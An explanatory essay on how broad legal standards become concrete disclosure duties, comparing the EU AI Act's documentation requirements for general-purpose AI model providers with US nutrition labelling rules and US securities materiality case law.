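# How regulators turn vague legal standards into documentation duties for AI

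## Broad standards, detailed rules and who writes them

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) often require developers to write documents, such as summaries of training data for the public, technical files for regulators and manuals for other businesses. Legislators tend to describe these documents in broad terms. They ask for a "sufficiently detailed" or "high-level" summary, or they demand "reasonable care" and leave developers to work out which records would prove it. Specification is the process of giving such a phrase definite content. Agencies, courts, standards bodies and developers all do some of this work, and what the documents contain depends a good deal on who does it and when.

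The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, is a clear example. Part of it covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into many products. The provider of such a model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. This includes companies based outside the EU. The legal text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page requires each provider to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training" its model.

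Suppose a mid-sized provider has to summarize its training data, which came from a few billion web pages, some licensed news archives, several public datasets and text generated by an older model. It could write one sentence saying that it trained the model on publicly available web text, licensed material and synthetic data, or it could list every website, which would take millions of lines. It would also have to decide whether to give sizes, whether to measure them in gigabytes or words, and whether to name the publishers that licensed the archives, when the contracts may forbid it. Both the sentence and the list are summaries, and the wording of the legal standard alone does not settle which is sufficient.

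The summary has to follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Article 56 also lists the adequate level of detail for the summary among the subjects for codes of practice, according to the amended text that the law firm Osborne Clarke published as *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). These codes are voluntary, and providers may follow them to show that they comply. The legislature therefore left the question of how much detail is enough to the people drafting the template and the codes.

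### What a rule costs and what a standard costs

"Sufficiently detailed" is a broad standard, which states an aim and leaves the exact content for later. A detailed rule, such as "list the top 10% of domain names", fixes its content before anyone acts. A statute usually contains both, sometimes in the same sentence. When a model crosses the threshold for the Act's strictest duties, its provider must notify the Commission "without delay" (a broad standard) and in any event within two weeks (a detailed rule). The provider must also report serious incidents "without undue delay", but the Act sets no deadline in days for those reports.

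The American legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared rules and standards by their costs. With a rule, the lawmaker works out once, in advance, what the law should require, so rules typically cost more to create. With a standard, that work falls on the people who must later follow it, their lawyers, and the judge or official who applies it to their conduct. When the conduct is frequent, these repeated costs exceed the one-time cost of writing a rule, but when it is rare, a detailed rule may not be worth drafting.

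Let a detailed rule cost *R* to write and *r* to apply to each act, and let a broad standard cost *S* to write and *s* to apply, where *R* is larger than *S* and *s* is larger than *r*. For *n* acts, the rule is cheaper overall when *R* + *nr* < *S* + *ns*, or *n* > (*R* − *S*)/(*s* − *r*). As an invented example, suppose an agency spends €5 million consulting on and drafting a detailed rule, or €0.5 million on a broad phrase. A firm then spends €15,000 applying the rule to one document, or €60,000 in legal advice and staff time applying the phrase. The rule is cheaper once firms write more than 100 documents in total.

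Kaplow also argued that people who can easily find out what the law requires are more likely to do it, so conduct tends to follow a published rule more closely than a standard whose content arrives after the fact. He distinguished how finely a law separates cases from when its author supplies those distinctions, a point he restated twenty years later in *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012). A rule can be crude ("state the number of documents"), and a judge who applies a standard can draw very fine lines. When a rule catches too much or too little, the problem may therefore be that it is crude, and a finer rule would fix it. An agency can also settle a disclosure form in advance but leave its content vague by including large empty boxes.

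### Frequent conduct, unstable facts

Every provider of an AI model must summarise its training data, and providers must keep their technical files up to date for as long as a model is in use. By Kaplow's reasoning, such recurring work favours detailed rules. It probably favours them more for training-data summaries, which every provider writes, than for documents on severe risks, which the Act requires only for the most advanced models. Few of those documents are needed, so there is a better case for wording that requirement broadly.

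The algebra leaves out time, and rules about AI go out of date quickly. If an agency has to rewrite its rule every year, only that year's documents count towards *n*. With the same invented figures and 40 new models a year, a rule that stays suitable for three years covers 120 models and repays its cost, while a rule that lasts one year covers 40 and does not. A rewrite usually costs less than the first draft, which weakens this result but does not remove it. The case for a detailed rule therefore depends on how cheaply it can be amended.

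The drafters of the AI Act seem to have had this in mind, because they put much of the detail that is likely to go out of date where the Commission can change it without new legislation. Systemic risk is the clearest case. The term covers the dangers that the most capable models may pose at scale, for example to public health, safety or fundamental rights. A model is classed as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which is a broad standard. The Act presumes such capabilities in any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Anyone with the training records can check whether a model passes that threshold, but the threshold will certainly go out of date. So a provider may argue that its model does not belong in the class despite its size, the Commission may designate a smaller model that does, and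 the Commission must adjust the threshold as technology changes.

The European Commission also uses a compute threshold at the lower boundary, to decide which models count as general-purpose. According to its *General FAQ* on the guidelines for model providers, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. A model above the threshold may still lack the generality to qualify, while a smaller one may have it.

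Detailed texts can also come too late. For high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, the Act relies on technical standards written by standards bodies, which fell behind. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk duties. In its preamble, the legislators blamed late standards and late supervisory arrangements in the member states for a compliance burden "heavier than expected". When nobody is ready to specify a broad standard, firms face the costs that Kaplow described without knowing when those costs will fall.

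His comparison also assumes that everyone knows what compliance costs, which is doubtful in AI. A developer knows how it kept its data records and how much work a fuller list would take, while an agency has to ask and has reason to distrust the answer. A broad standard spares the agency this inquiry and lets the developer, which knows more, decide what to document. That works well if the developer wants to inform its readers, but one that wants to disclose as little as possible can choose the narrowest reading of the standard it can defend.

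### Who can fill in the words, and with what force

Several kinds of author can turn a broad phrase into definite content, and their texts differ in legal force.

| Author | Text | Legal force | Instance under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Statute and annexes | Binding | Annex XI, the minimum contents of the technical documentation |
| Agency with delegated power | Regulation | Binding | The Commission's power to amend Annexes XI and XII |
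| Agency | Mandatory template | Binding where a statute requires its use | The template for the training-data summary |
| Agency | Guidance | Not binding on courts; a sign of how the agency will enforce | The guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| Outside experts, firms and civil society, with an agency as convenor | Code of practice | Voluntary; a firm may rely on it to show compliance | The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice |
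| Standards body | Technical standard | Usually voluntary; some carry a legal presumption | A harmonised standard under Article 53(4) |
| Court | Judgment | Binding on the parties, and a guide or precedent for later cases | Rulings of the Court of Justice of the European Union |
| Agency and one firm | Settlement | Binding on the parties only | Commitments that a provider offers the Commission |
| The firm | Its own method | None until an agency or court accepts it | "Alternative adequate means" of compliance |

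Whether a text is legally binding is a poor guide to how much it matters in practice. For example, the European Commission concedes that its guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on those guidelines, so a provider that prefers another reading is relying on winning a lawsuit that may take years.

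Codes of practice work in a similar way. Nobody has to sign one, but a provider that doesn't, and has no harmonised standard to follow, must show the Commission by "alternative adequate means" that it complies and explain why those means are adequate. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal. A provider that follows one enjoys a presumption of conformity, which means it is legally assumed to comply with the duties the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Providers may rely on a code only until such a standard appears. The Act also allowed the Commission to write binding common rules by itself if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, so firms that wanted a say in the wording had good reason to help draft the code.

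Courts usually act last, because a judge rules only after somebody has published a document and somebody else has objected to it. The ruling concerns that document, but other firms can read it before they act, so the broad standard starts to work more like a rule. Settlements have a similar but weaker effect, since they bind the firm that signs and competitors study them for hints.

### Three readers

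The amount of detail needed also depends on the reader. Article 53 of the Act requires a separate document for each of three audiences.

The provider gives authorities the technical documentation on request. It covers the model's architecture, training process, data, computing power, energy consumption and test results, and officials must keep it confidential. Downstream providers, the Commission's term for businesses that build products on the model, get a document about its intended tasks, its limits, its inputs and outputs, and how to integrate it. The provider must supply this document without being asked. The public gets the training-data summary.

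Each document would describe a large crawl of web pages differently. An official may want to know how the provider collected and filtered the pages and how much computing power it used on them. A company planning an Estonian customer-service tool wants to know whether the crawl held much Estonian, because that affects how the tool will fail. A photographer wants to know whether the crawler visited her website and respected her refusal, but she doesn't need the energy figures. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the template similarly states that rightsholders should be able to judge what types of content a provider used and how far it kept to the conditions for lawful text and data mining.

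The Act specifies the first two documents in more detail than the public summary. Annexes list the minimum contents of both. The document for downstream businesses must also give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and let them meet their own legal duties. The public summary has no annex, so its contents depend almost entirely on the template.

Providers' interest in secrecy conflicts with what these readers need to know. Officials can see almost anything, because confidentiality rules protect the file. The duty towards downstream businesses lets providers protect trade secrets. Competitors can read the public summary, so providers have the most reason to keep it brief. The photographer has to rely on that summary, though she may need the finest detail of any reader, a single domain name.

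A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights (the numbers that training produces) and architecture public, does not have to write the documents for authorities and downstream businesses unless the model carries systemic risk. It must still publish a summary of the training content, as the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* confirms. This fits the Act's logic, since people can test an open model themselves but cannot reliably work out its training data from the weights.

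### Dates, powers and fines

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models that were already on the market have until 2 August 2027, according to Eduverse's reproduction of the official text, *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The duties carried no sanctions for the first year because the article on fines did not yet apply. The AI Office promised during that year to treat signatories of the code as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment.

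The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a confidential channel for downstream providers to report the makers of the models they build on, and another for whistleblowers. The Commission's general complaint tool covers infringements by providers of AI systems, the finished products, so a photographer's objection to a model's training summary does not fit neatly into any of these channels.

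The European Commission can now request documents, demand access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted or withdrawn. Under *Article 101*, it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million, so a small firm's maximum fine can be far more than 3% of its turnover.

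A provider can be fined for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in reply to a formal request, even if its original document was adequate. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) therefore advised providers to check that their technical file, downstream information, copyright policy and training-data summary agree with one another. When the Commission sets the amount of a fine, it must take into account the commitments a provider has made under a code of practice, so the voluntary code has some weight in a binding decision. The Court of Justice may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

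The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the AI Office's first tool of choice. The Office expects to intensify these dialogues and to keep its formal powers for cases in which they fail. The dialogues are quick and can follow the technology closely, but each is between one firm and the regulator, so other providers and the public may never learn how much detail the two agreed was enough.

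## Food labels: a fixed format set by an agency

The EU's documentation duties for AI models are too recent to show how an official form works over decades, but American food labels can. Most packaged food in the United States carries a boxed table headed "Nutrition Facts", so a shopper can compare two cereals by holding the boxes side by side. The law behind the table uses phrases about as broad as "sufficiently detailed", and a single agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), turned them into a form with fixed fields, units and type sizes.

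### From general aims to a regulation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set a standard format for nutrition information in 1973, before it became generally compulsory. Producers had to use it only if they added a nutrient to a food or made a nutrition claim about it. By 1990 more than half of packaged foods carried nutrition information, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science.

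The U.S. Congress then made labels compulsory for most foods in the *Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990*. The act listed nine nutrients whose amounts had to appear, but some of its other requirements were broad. A serving was "an amount customarily consumed", and the label had to let the public "readily observe and comprehend" the information and understand "its relative significance in the context of a total daily diet". Congress left the FDA's parent department to decide how much of each food people customarily eat and what a label must show for shoppers to judge how the food fits into their daily diet.

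To prevent delay, Congress also required the department to propose regulations within 12 months and finish them within 24. If it missed the later date, the proposed text would become final automatically, so a company that disliked the proposal gained nothing by stalling. The main rule, FDA's *Food Labeling* (1993), appeared in January, about two months after the deadline. By contrast, when the EU's technical standards for high-risk AI ran late, legislators postponed the duties.

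For raw fruit, vegetables and fish, Congress first called for voluntary labeling guidelines covering the 20 most popular varieties of each. Binding rules would follow only if too few shops complied. The EU used a similar threat to support its code of practice for general-purpose AI models.

### How the regulation fixes each line

The FDA's rule on the label is 21 CFR 101.9, in the Code of Federal Regulations. The current text, published online in the eCFR, settles in detail most of the questions Congress left open.

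The table must show calories and 14 other items, from total fat to potassium, under fixed names and in a fixed order. A producer may not add a nutrient that the regulation does not name. Congress let the department change the list when that would help people eat well. The list no longer includes complex carbohydrates, which were in the Act, and now includes trans fat and added sugars. The regulation also defines the items. Total carbohydrate, for example, is a food's weight minus its protein, fat, moisture and ash. Factory-made fibre counts as dietary fibre only if the FDA has found that it benefits health.

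To define "customarily consumed", the FDA used national surveys of what Americans eat, first from the 1970s and 1980s and later from 2003 to 2008. From these it set a "reference amount" for more than a hundred kinds of food, such as 30 g for cookies, 360 mL for soft drinks, and 15, 40 or 60 g for ready-to-eat breakfast cereals, depending mainly on density. These amounts describe what people eat and are not dietary advice. Anyone can petition the FDA to change an amount, with consumption data to support the request.

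A producer then converts the reference amount into a serving that a customer can picture. For food in separate pieces, the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) makes the answer depend on the weight of one piece:

| Weight of one piece, as a share of the reference amount | Serving on the label |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | The number of whole pieces closest to the reference amount |
| More than 50%, less than 67% | One piece or two, as the producer chooses |
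| 67% or more, less than 200% | One piece |
| 200% to 300% | About one reference amount, with a second column for the whole piece |

FDA's *Food Labeling* (2016), which revised the serving-size rules, requires packages that hold two to three reference amounts to have a second column with figures for the entire package.

The "percent Daily Value" column addresses the legal standard's phrase about a total daily diet. The FDA set a daily reference amount for most nutrients, such as 78 g of fat, 20 g of saturated fat and 2,300 mg of sodium, and based several of them on a 2,000-calorie diet. Producers divide the amount in a serving by the reference amount and print the percentage. Few people eat exactly 2,000 calories, but shoppers can compare products because every producer uses the same reference amounts.

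The regulation leaves label designers little to decide. On a standard label, the word "Calories" must be in type of at least 16 points, and the number beside it at least 22. Thin lines must separate the nutrients, and letters should never touch. Small packages may use abbreviations or a more compact table.

The last part of the regulation covers checking. The sample consists of 12 units, one from each of 12 randomly chosen shipping cases of the same lot, which a laboratory combines and analyses. It uses the published methods of AOAC International, an association that validates chemical tests, or another reliable method if none of those fits. The FDA then compares the result with the label, and the permitted error runs in the direction that protects the consumer:

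- Vitamins, minerals, protein and fibre that the producer added must reach at least 100% of the declared amount.
- Where they occur naturally in the food, they must reach at least 80%.
- Calories, sugars, fats, cholesterol and sodium may exceed the declared amount by no more than 20%.

The FDA allows a food to contain more vitamin C or less salt than its label shows, within reason. It also takes no action over gaps smaller than the normal variability of the laboratory method. A cautious producer may therefore round its sodium figure up a little, which makes the label slightly less accurate but does not harm the reader.

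Producers may use an FDA-approved nutrient database instead of testing every product. A firm that cannot practicably meet the requirements can ask the agency in writing for an alternative.

### One label, worked through

A hypothetical cookie weighs 11 g and comes in a 330 g box. The reference amount for cookies is 30 g. One cookie is 37% of that, so the producer must declare the number of whole cookies whose total weight is closest to 30 g. Three cookies weigh 33 g and two weigh 22 g, so the serving is "3 cookies (33 g)" and the box holds 10 servings.

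Suppose 100 g of these cookies contain 22 g of fat (9 g saturated and 1.3 g trans), 66 g of carbohydrate (including 31 g of added sugars), 5.2 g of protein and 380 mg of sodium. The producer multiplies each figure by 0.33 and then applies the rounding rule for that nutrient. It can calculate calories by counting 9 per gram of fat and 4 per gram of carbohydrate or protein. The main lines are as follows.

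| Item | Calculated per serving | Printed amount | Daily figure | Printed percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calories | 159 | 160 | none | none |
| Total fat | 7.26 g | 7 g | 78 g | 9% |
| Saturated fat | 2.97 g | 3 g | 20 g | 15% |
| Trans fat | 0.43 g | 0 g | none | none |
| Sodium | 125.4 mg | 125 mg | 2,300 mg | 5% |
| Total carbohydrate | 21.8 g | 22 g | 275 g | 8% |
| Added sugars | 10.2 g | 10 g | 50 g | 20% |
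| Protein | 1.72 g | 2 g | 50 g | optional |

If the FDA tests the cookies, it can find up to 150 mg of sodium per serving (the printed 125 mg plus 20%) before the label breaks the law. Protein must reach 1.6 g, which is 80% of the printed 2 g, and the cookies pass with 1.72 g. If they contained only 1.55 g, the label would still round to "2 g", but the cookies would fall short of 1.6 g. The producer would have followed one paragraph of the regulation and broken another, unless the allowance for laboratory variability covered the shortfall. OFW Law's *Declaring Small Amounts of Nutrients and Dietary Ingredients on Nutrition Labels* describes draft guidance that the FDA issued in July 2015 because of this conflict. The FDA explains in a guide for small businesses that guidance does not bind the agency or anyone else. Both paragraphs remain in the regulation, so even this detailed rule leaves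 some decisions to the FDA's discretion.

### Below half a gram

The cookies' label listed zero trans fat because amounts below 0.5 g per serving appear as zero. Trans fat raises the risk of heart disease and comes mainly from partially hydrogenated oils, which manufacturers made by treating vegetable oil with hydrogen. FDA's *Food Labeling* (2003), a rule partly prompted by a consumer group's petition, required a separate line for trans fat under saturated fat from January 2006.

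The FDA applies the same cut-off to total fat, where it matters little because half a gram is less than 1% of the daily figure of 78 g. But even small amounts of trans fat carry risk, and there is no daily figure to judge them against. Someone who eats nine of the invented cookies gets almost 1.3 g of trans fat, though the label implies there is none.

The serving size can determine whether a label shows any trans fat. If the producer bakes the same dough into 20 g cookies, each is 66.7% of the reference amount, just inside the band in which the producer may choose a serving of one cookie or two. One cookie contains 0.26 g of trans fat, so the label shows 0 g, while two contain 0.52 g, so it shows 0.5 g. Foods with tiny servings can contain a higher proportion of trans fat and still show zero: the reference amount for powdered coffee creamer is 2 g, so a creamer could be almost a quarter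 trans fat by weight. Brazil allows a zero only up to 0.2 g per serving, according to *Serving Size and Nutrition Labelling*, so the 11 g cookies could not show one there. The same question of where to draw the lines applies to the size bands in the EU's training-data form.

In *Prevalence of Partially Hydrogenated Oils in US Packaged Foods, 2012*, Clapp, Curtis and colleagues (2014) searched the ingredient lists of 4,340 top-selling products for the words "partially hydrogenated". The words appeared on 391 products (9%), of which 330 (84%) declared 0 g of trans fat. Among cookies, 76 of 218 products contained the oils, and 68 of those 76 declared zero. The study could not determine whether these products contained a trace of trans fat or 0.49 g, so it does not prove that producers aimed to stay just under the cut-off for declaring zero. It does show that shoppers had to read the ingredient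 list, which has no such cut-off, to see that a product declaring 0 g contained these oils.

### "Healthy" and "natural"

The 1990 Act regulates words as well as numbers. A producer may describe the level of a nutrient only in terms the government has defined by regulation, and Congress listed several for it to define, including "free", "low", "light" and "high". "Healthy" also counts as a claim about nutrient levels when a producer uses it to suggest something about a food's nutrients.

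The FDA's 1994 definition of "healthy" limited total fat, saturated fat, cholesterol and sodium, and required minimum amounts of nutrients such as vitamin C, iron or fibre, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA issues final “healthy” rule*. The test was clear, but it became outdated. Salmon and nuts failed because of their fat, while fortified white bread and highly sweetened cereal could pass, as FDLI's *FDA Final Rule Updates the Healthy Nutrient Content Claim* (2025) notes.

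In December 2024 the FDA replaced its definition of "healthy." A food must now contain a certain amount from a recommended food group, such as fruit or whole grains, and stay within limits for saturated fat, sodium and added sugars (FDA, 2024). The saturated-fat limit varies by food, from 10% of the Daily Value (2 g) for dairy products and eggs to 15% (3 g) for main dishes (FoodNavigator, *FDA issues final rule on 'healthy' claim, updates requirements*, 2024).

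The new definition took effect on 28 April 2025, after a freeze on new regulations delayed it by two months, and producers have until 25 February 2028 to comply. Until then, a sweetened cereal that qualifies under the 1994 test may still be labeled "healthy", so shoppers can see the word used with two legal meanings. The FDA proposed the change in September 2022, so updating the definition of one word will have taken almost five and a half years. Under Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards, this slowness would count as a drawback of a detailed rule, and it affects shoppers as well as the agency.

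The nutrition table does not show how much whole grain a cereal contains, so checking the new "healthy" claim requires paperwork. Producers must keep supporting records for at least two years, according to Cooley's *FDA Publishes Rule Updating ‘Healthy’ Nutrient Content Claim* (2025). "Healthy" is a regulated claim only in a nutritional context, according to Mondaq's *FDA's Final Rule on the Implied Nutrient Content Claim Healthy*, and this limit can matter in private lawsuits.

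The FDA never defined "natural" by regulation. Its informal policy, from 1993, is that a natural food contains nothing artificial or synthetic that a buyer would not normally expect in it. In 2015 the agency asked the public whether it should define the word, and years later it had still issued no definition.

No federal regulation defines "natural", so buyers have challenged the word through class actions, in which a few buyers sue on behalf of all. The 1990 Act stops states from imposing their own requirements on nutrient claims, so a producer that meets the federal definition of "healthy" has a strong defence against a suit under state law. Producers that use "natural" lack that protection. In *Holk v. Snapple* (2009), a federal appeals court allowed a suit over "all natural" drinks sweetened with high-fructose corn syrup, because the FDA's informal policy did not have the legal force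 to displace state law. Buyers have also sued over genetically modified maize and synthetic vitamins in foods labelled "natural". In 2013 PepsiCo agreed to pay $9 million to settle claims about its Naked juices and to stop calling them "all natural".

After such a settlement, the next producer still has to guess what the word means. The old definition of "healthy" was poor science by the time it was replaced, but a producer could at least check its product against it before printing the label.

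### Readers or producers

The broadest evidence on whether labels changed what people eat comes from *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2019), which pooled 60 intervention studies from 11 countries with about two million observations. The studies covered packages, menus and shelf signs, so the results are not specific to the American nutrition table.

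| Outcome | Change with labelling | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers: calories | −6.6% | −8.8% to −4.4% | 31 |
| Consumers: total fat | −10.6% | −17.7% to −3.5% | 13 |
| Consumers: other unhealthy options | −13.0% | −25.7% to −0.2% | 16 |
| Consumers: vegetables | +13.5% | 2.4% to 24.6% | 5 |
| Producers: sodium in products | −8.9% | −17.3% to −0.6% | 4 |
| Producers: artificial trans fat in products | −64.3% | −91.1% to −37.5% | 3 |

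The effects on consumers are modest. Tufts Now's *Front and center* (2018) reports no significant change in how much saturated fat, fruit or whole grain people ate. Many of the studies were not randomised, and the restaurant studies often looked at a single meal, so diners who ate less may have made up for it later. The largest change in the table, the fall in trans fat, comes from only three studies and has a wide confidence interval, though even the low end is a cut of more than a third.

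The study's senior author, Dariush Mozaffarian, noted that both components producers reduced are additives. It is easier for a baker to replace one oil with another than to take the calories out of a cake, so labels may change products mostly where a cheap substitute exists.

Trans fat in the United States fits that account. *Potential of trans fats policies to reduce socioeconomic inequalities in mortality*, a modelling study for England, cites a market analysis which found that producers cut the trans fat in 66% of processed foods between 2007 and 2011, and that average content fell by 49%. The analysis began a year after the label became mandatory, so it missed any changes producers made in advance. The FDA estimated that consumption fell by about 78% between 2003 and 2012, and credited the label and the new recipes that followed, according to Mondaq's *FDA Makes Final Determination on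 Partially Hydrogenated Oils*. Supermarket Perimeter's *F.D.A. finalizes ban on partially hydrogenated oils* gives the agency's 2003 figure as 4.6 g a day for the average adult, which would imply roughly 1 g in 2012.

These are before-and-after comparisons, and the label was not the only thing that changed. CSPI's *FDA*, a statement from the Center for Science in the Public Interest, which filed the original petition, also credits lawsuits and local restaurant bans, above all New York City's. The label probably accounts for much of the change in packaged food, which the restaurant bans did not cover, but nobody can cleanly separate its effect from that of the publicity around it.

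The trans fat label seems to have worked mainly by leading producers to change their recipes, so even people who never read labels ate less trans fat. Producers had little reason to do this unless they expected customers, journalists or campaigners to notice the number, though a few attentive readers may be enough. Being able to declare zero probably helped too, because zero is the only figure in the table that people can interpret without knowing about nutrition, and producers could declare it without removing every trace of trans fat.

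Later research on front-of-package labels suggests that this ease of reading matters for both shoppers and producers. Shangguan and colleagues found no consistent difference between types of label, but they had few studies to compare. *Impact of color-coded and warning nutrition labelling schemes*, which pooled 134 studies, associated nutrient warnings with 3.6 times the odds of choosing a healthier product, against 1.5 times for traffic-light colours. *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices*, a review of 39 articles, found that producers changed recipes after the introduction of labels that interpret the numbers, but not after labels that only state them.

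Chile requires "high in" warnings on food labels. *Changes in Nutrient Declaration after the Food Labeling and Advertising Law* found that declared sugar, sodium and energy fell in the most consumed packaged foods between 2013 and 2019, but changed little in pastries and ice cream, which are harder to reformulate. These figures come from the labels, and about 70 to 80% of products in Chile comply with labelling rules.

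Disclosure did not remove trans fat entirely. In 2015 the FDA determined that partially hydrogenated oils were no longer "generally recognized as safe", and FDA's *Trans Fat* gives 18 June 2018 as the date after which manufacturers could no longer add them for most uses. The last products could be sold until January 2021. By then the labels had already led many producers to find substitutes, which must have made the ban easier to impose.

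### What the fixed format depended on

The FDA could prescribe such an exact format because much of the groundwork already existed. Chemists agreed on how to measure fat and protein, and the regulation still takes its calorie factors from a government handbook last revised in 1973. Government surveys had recorded how much people ate, and producers had used a voluntary format for almost twenty years. Labels are also numerous and similar to one another, which makes a detailed rule worth the effort of writing.

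A fixed format needs an agreed unit. Serving size is a convention, unlike a gram of fat, and the 20 g cookie shows how a producer can use the freedom this leaves. The FDA limited that freedom by setting reference amounts, which it could do only because it could survey people's eating habits.

It also needs a test that gives nearly the same answer whoever runs it. Two competent laboratories that analyse the same 12 boxes should agree closely on the sodium, and the 20% margin covers most of the remaining difference. Without such a test, a tolerance would mean little, since nobody could tell how far the label was from the true value.

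Finally, someone has to be able to check the label without relying on the producer's word. An inspector can take boxes from a warehouse, have a laboratory test the food, and compare the result with the printed number. Congress also let state governments bring their own cases after giving federal officials 30 days' notice.

Added sugars are harder to check. A laboratory can measure the total sugar in a fruit yogurt, but it cannot tell how much came from the fruit and how much the producer added. For foods that mix the two, the regulation requires the producer to keep written records of what it added for at least two years and to hand them over on request. If the records are missing, the food is "misbranded", which is a violation of the law even if the printed figure is right. A developer's account of its training data is more like the added sugars line on a label than the sodium line.

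## Material information: securities disclosure settled case by case

Much of what public companies in the United States must disclose depends on whether a fact is "material", which roughly means important enough to affect a reasonable investor's decision. Companies make these disclosures in annual reports, quarterly reports and announcements of sudden events, under the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises the stock markets. No agency has reduced the standard to a form like the one on a box of cookies. Courts and the SEC have spent about fifty years working out what "material" means, mostly in particular cases, and have repeatedly refused to define it by a number.

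### "Would", not "might"

The usual test of materiality comes from a lawsuit over a takeover. National Industries had bought 34% of TSC Industries and placed its nominees in five of the ten seats on TSC's board. The two companies then asked TSC's shareholders to approve a sale of TSC's assets to National, and sent them a proxy statement, the document shareholders receive before a vote. Northway, a shareholder, sued over what the statement left out. National was paying partly in warrants, which are rights to buy shares later. The warrants traded at $5.25, but the investment bank that had judged the terms fair put their value at about $3.50. At that value, and at the share prices of early November 1969, the premium for TSC's common shareholders fell from 22% to 2%.

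In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court defined a material omission as one that would, with "substantial likelihood", matter to a reasonable shareholder who was choosing how to vote. The fact need not change the vote, but it must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available. The Court rejected an appeals court's looser test, under which a fact was material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important, and overturned that court's decision to rule for Northway without a trial. The justices worried that executives who feared a lawsuit over every omission would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information".

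National and TSC responded on the warrants by measuring the premium against prices in early October, when they set the terms. On that basis, the premium was still 14% for the common shares. The justices declined to rule that 14% was too small to be substantial. They left such judgments for trial, unless a fact is so obviously important that reasonable people could not disagree. A company writing a proxy statement therefore cannot be sure in advance that it is complete.

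### Probability and magnitude

Many important facts concern events that may never happen, such as a merger under negotiation. Basic, which made heat-resistant materials for the steel industry, discussed a merger with Combustion Engineering for about two years. During that time it publicly denied three times that it was negotiating or knew of any development that would explain the heavy trading in its shares. In December 1978 it announced a merger at $46 a share, and people who had sold in the meantime sued. Basic argued that merger talks become material only when both sides have agreed on price and structure. Some appeals courts had accepted this rule because managers could apply it easily and early talks often collapse.

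In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a rule that merger talks become material only once the companies agree on price and structure. The Court reasoned that a test in which one fact always decides materiality must cover either too much or too little. It extended the test from *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) to fraud claims by people who trade shares. For uncertain events, it adopted an approach from an earlier appeals case, which weighs the probability of the event against its magnitude for the company. A buyout matters so much to a small company that talks about one can be material while they are still likely to fail. Evidence of probability includes board resolutions and instructions to bankers, while evidence of magnitude includes the size of the two companies and the likely premium over the market price.

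Suppose a company earns $500 million a year and faces a lawsuit with a 5% chance of costing it $200 million, or 40% of a year's earnings. The expected loss is 0.05 × $200 million = $10 million, which is 2% of earnings. Few investors would care about a certain loss of $10 million, but more would want to know about the lawsuit, because losing $200 million could force the company to cut its dividend or break the terms of its loans. The justices called for balancing the probability of an event against its size, but never said to do so by multiplying the two.

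The company also estimates the probability itself. If its lawyers put the chance of a $200 million loss at 2%, the expected loss is $4 million, but if they put it at 15%, the expected loss is $30 million, or 6% of earnings. Outsiders can hardly check the estimate, even after the case ends.

The choice of measure can matter even more. A single $200 million payment in the lawsuit is 2% of this company's market value, so a 5% chance of paying it is an expected loss of 0.1% of that value. If the company instead has a 5% chance of permanently losing a product that earns it $200 million every year, about 40% of its value is at stake, and the expected loss is 2% of its value, or $200 million. Both cases fit the description "a 5% chance of a loss equal to 40% of earnings". A cautious lawyer would probably advise the company to disclose the threat to the product, but could defend either disclosing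 the lawsuit or omitting it.

### Numbered items and the 5% habit

A company can't tell from the word "material" alone which subjects to write about, or when. The SEC settles that in Regulation S-K, a list of numbered items that companies work through in their reports and in documents for selling shares. Item 101 covers the business, Item 103 lawsuits and Item 105 the main risks. Item 303 requires managers to explain the results, including known trends that are reasonably likely to have a material effect. A few items contain detailed rules. Under Item 103, for example, a company can generally leave out a claim for damages of no more than 10% of its current assets. Most items set only the subject, and the company decides which facts about it are material.

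Accountants had avoided that decision with a common rule of thumb that an error of less than 5% in an item in the accounts was immaterial unless it involved something egregious, such as theft by senior managers. In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), the SEC's staff accepted 5% as a first step in the analysis but rejected it as a substitute for the rest.

The staff's example was a set of errors that together overstated net income by 4% and earnings per share by two cents. Such a company might report 52 cents a share when it had really earned 50. If analysts had expected 51, the error would hide a disappointing year. The staff listed this among the circumstances that can make a small error material, along with errors that:

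- turn a loss into a profit,
- keep a company within the terms of its loans,
- raise managers' pay, or
- conceal an unlawful transaction.

They were especially wary of managers who deliberately misstate earnings by just less than the threshold, since those managers presumably believed investors would care about the difference.

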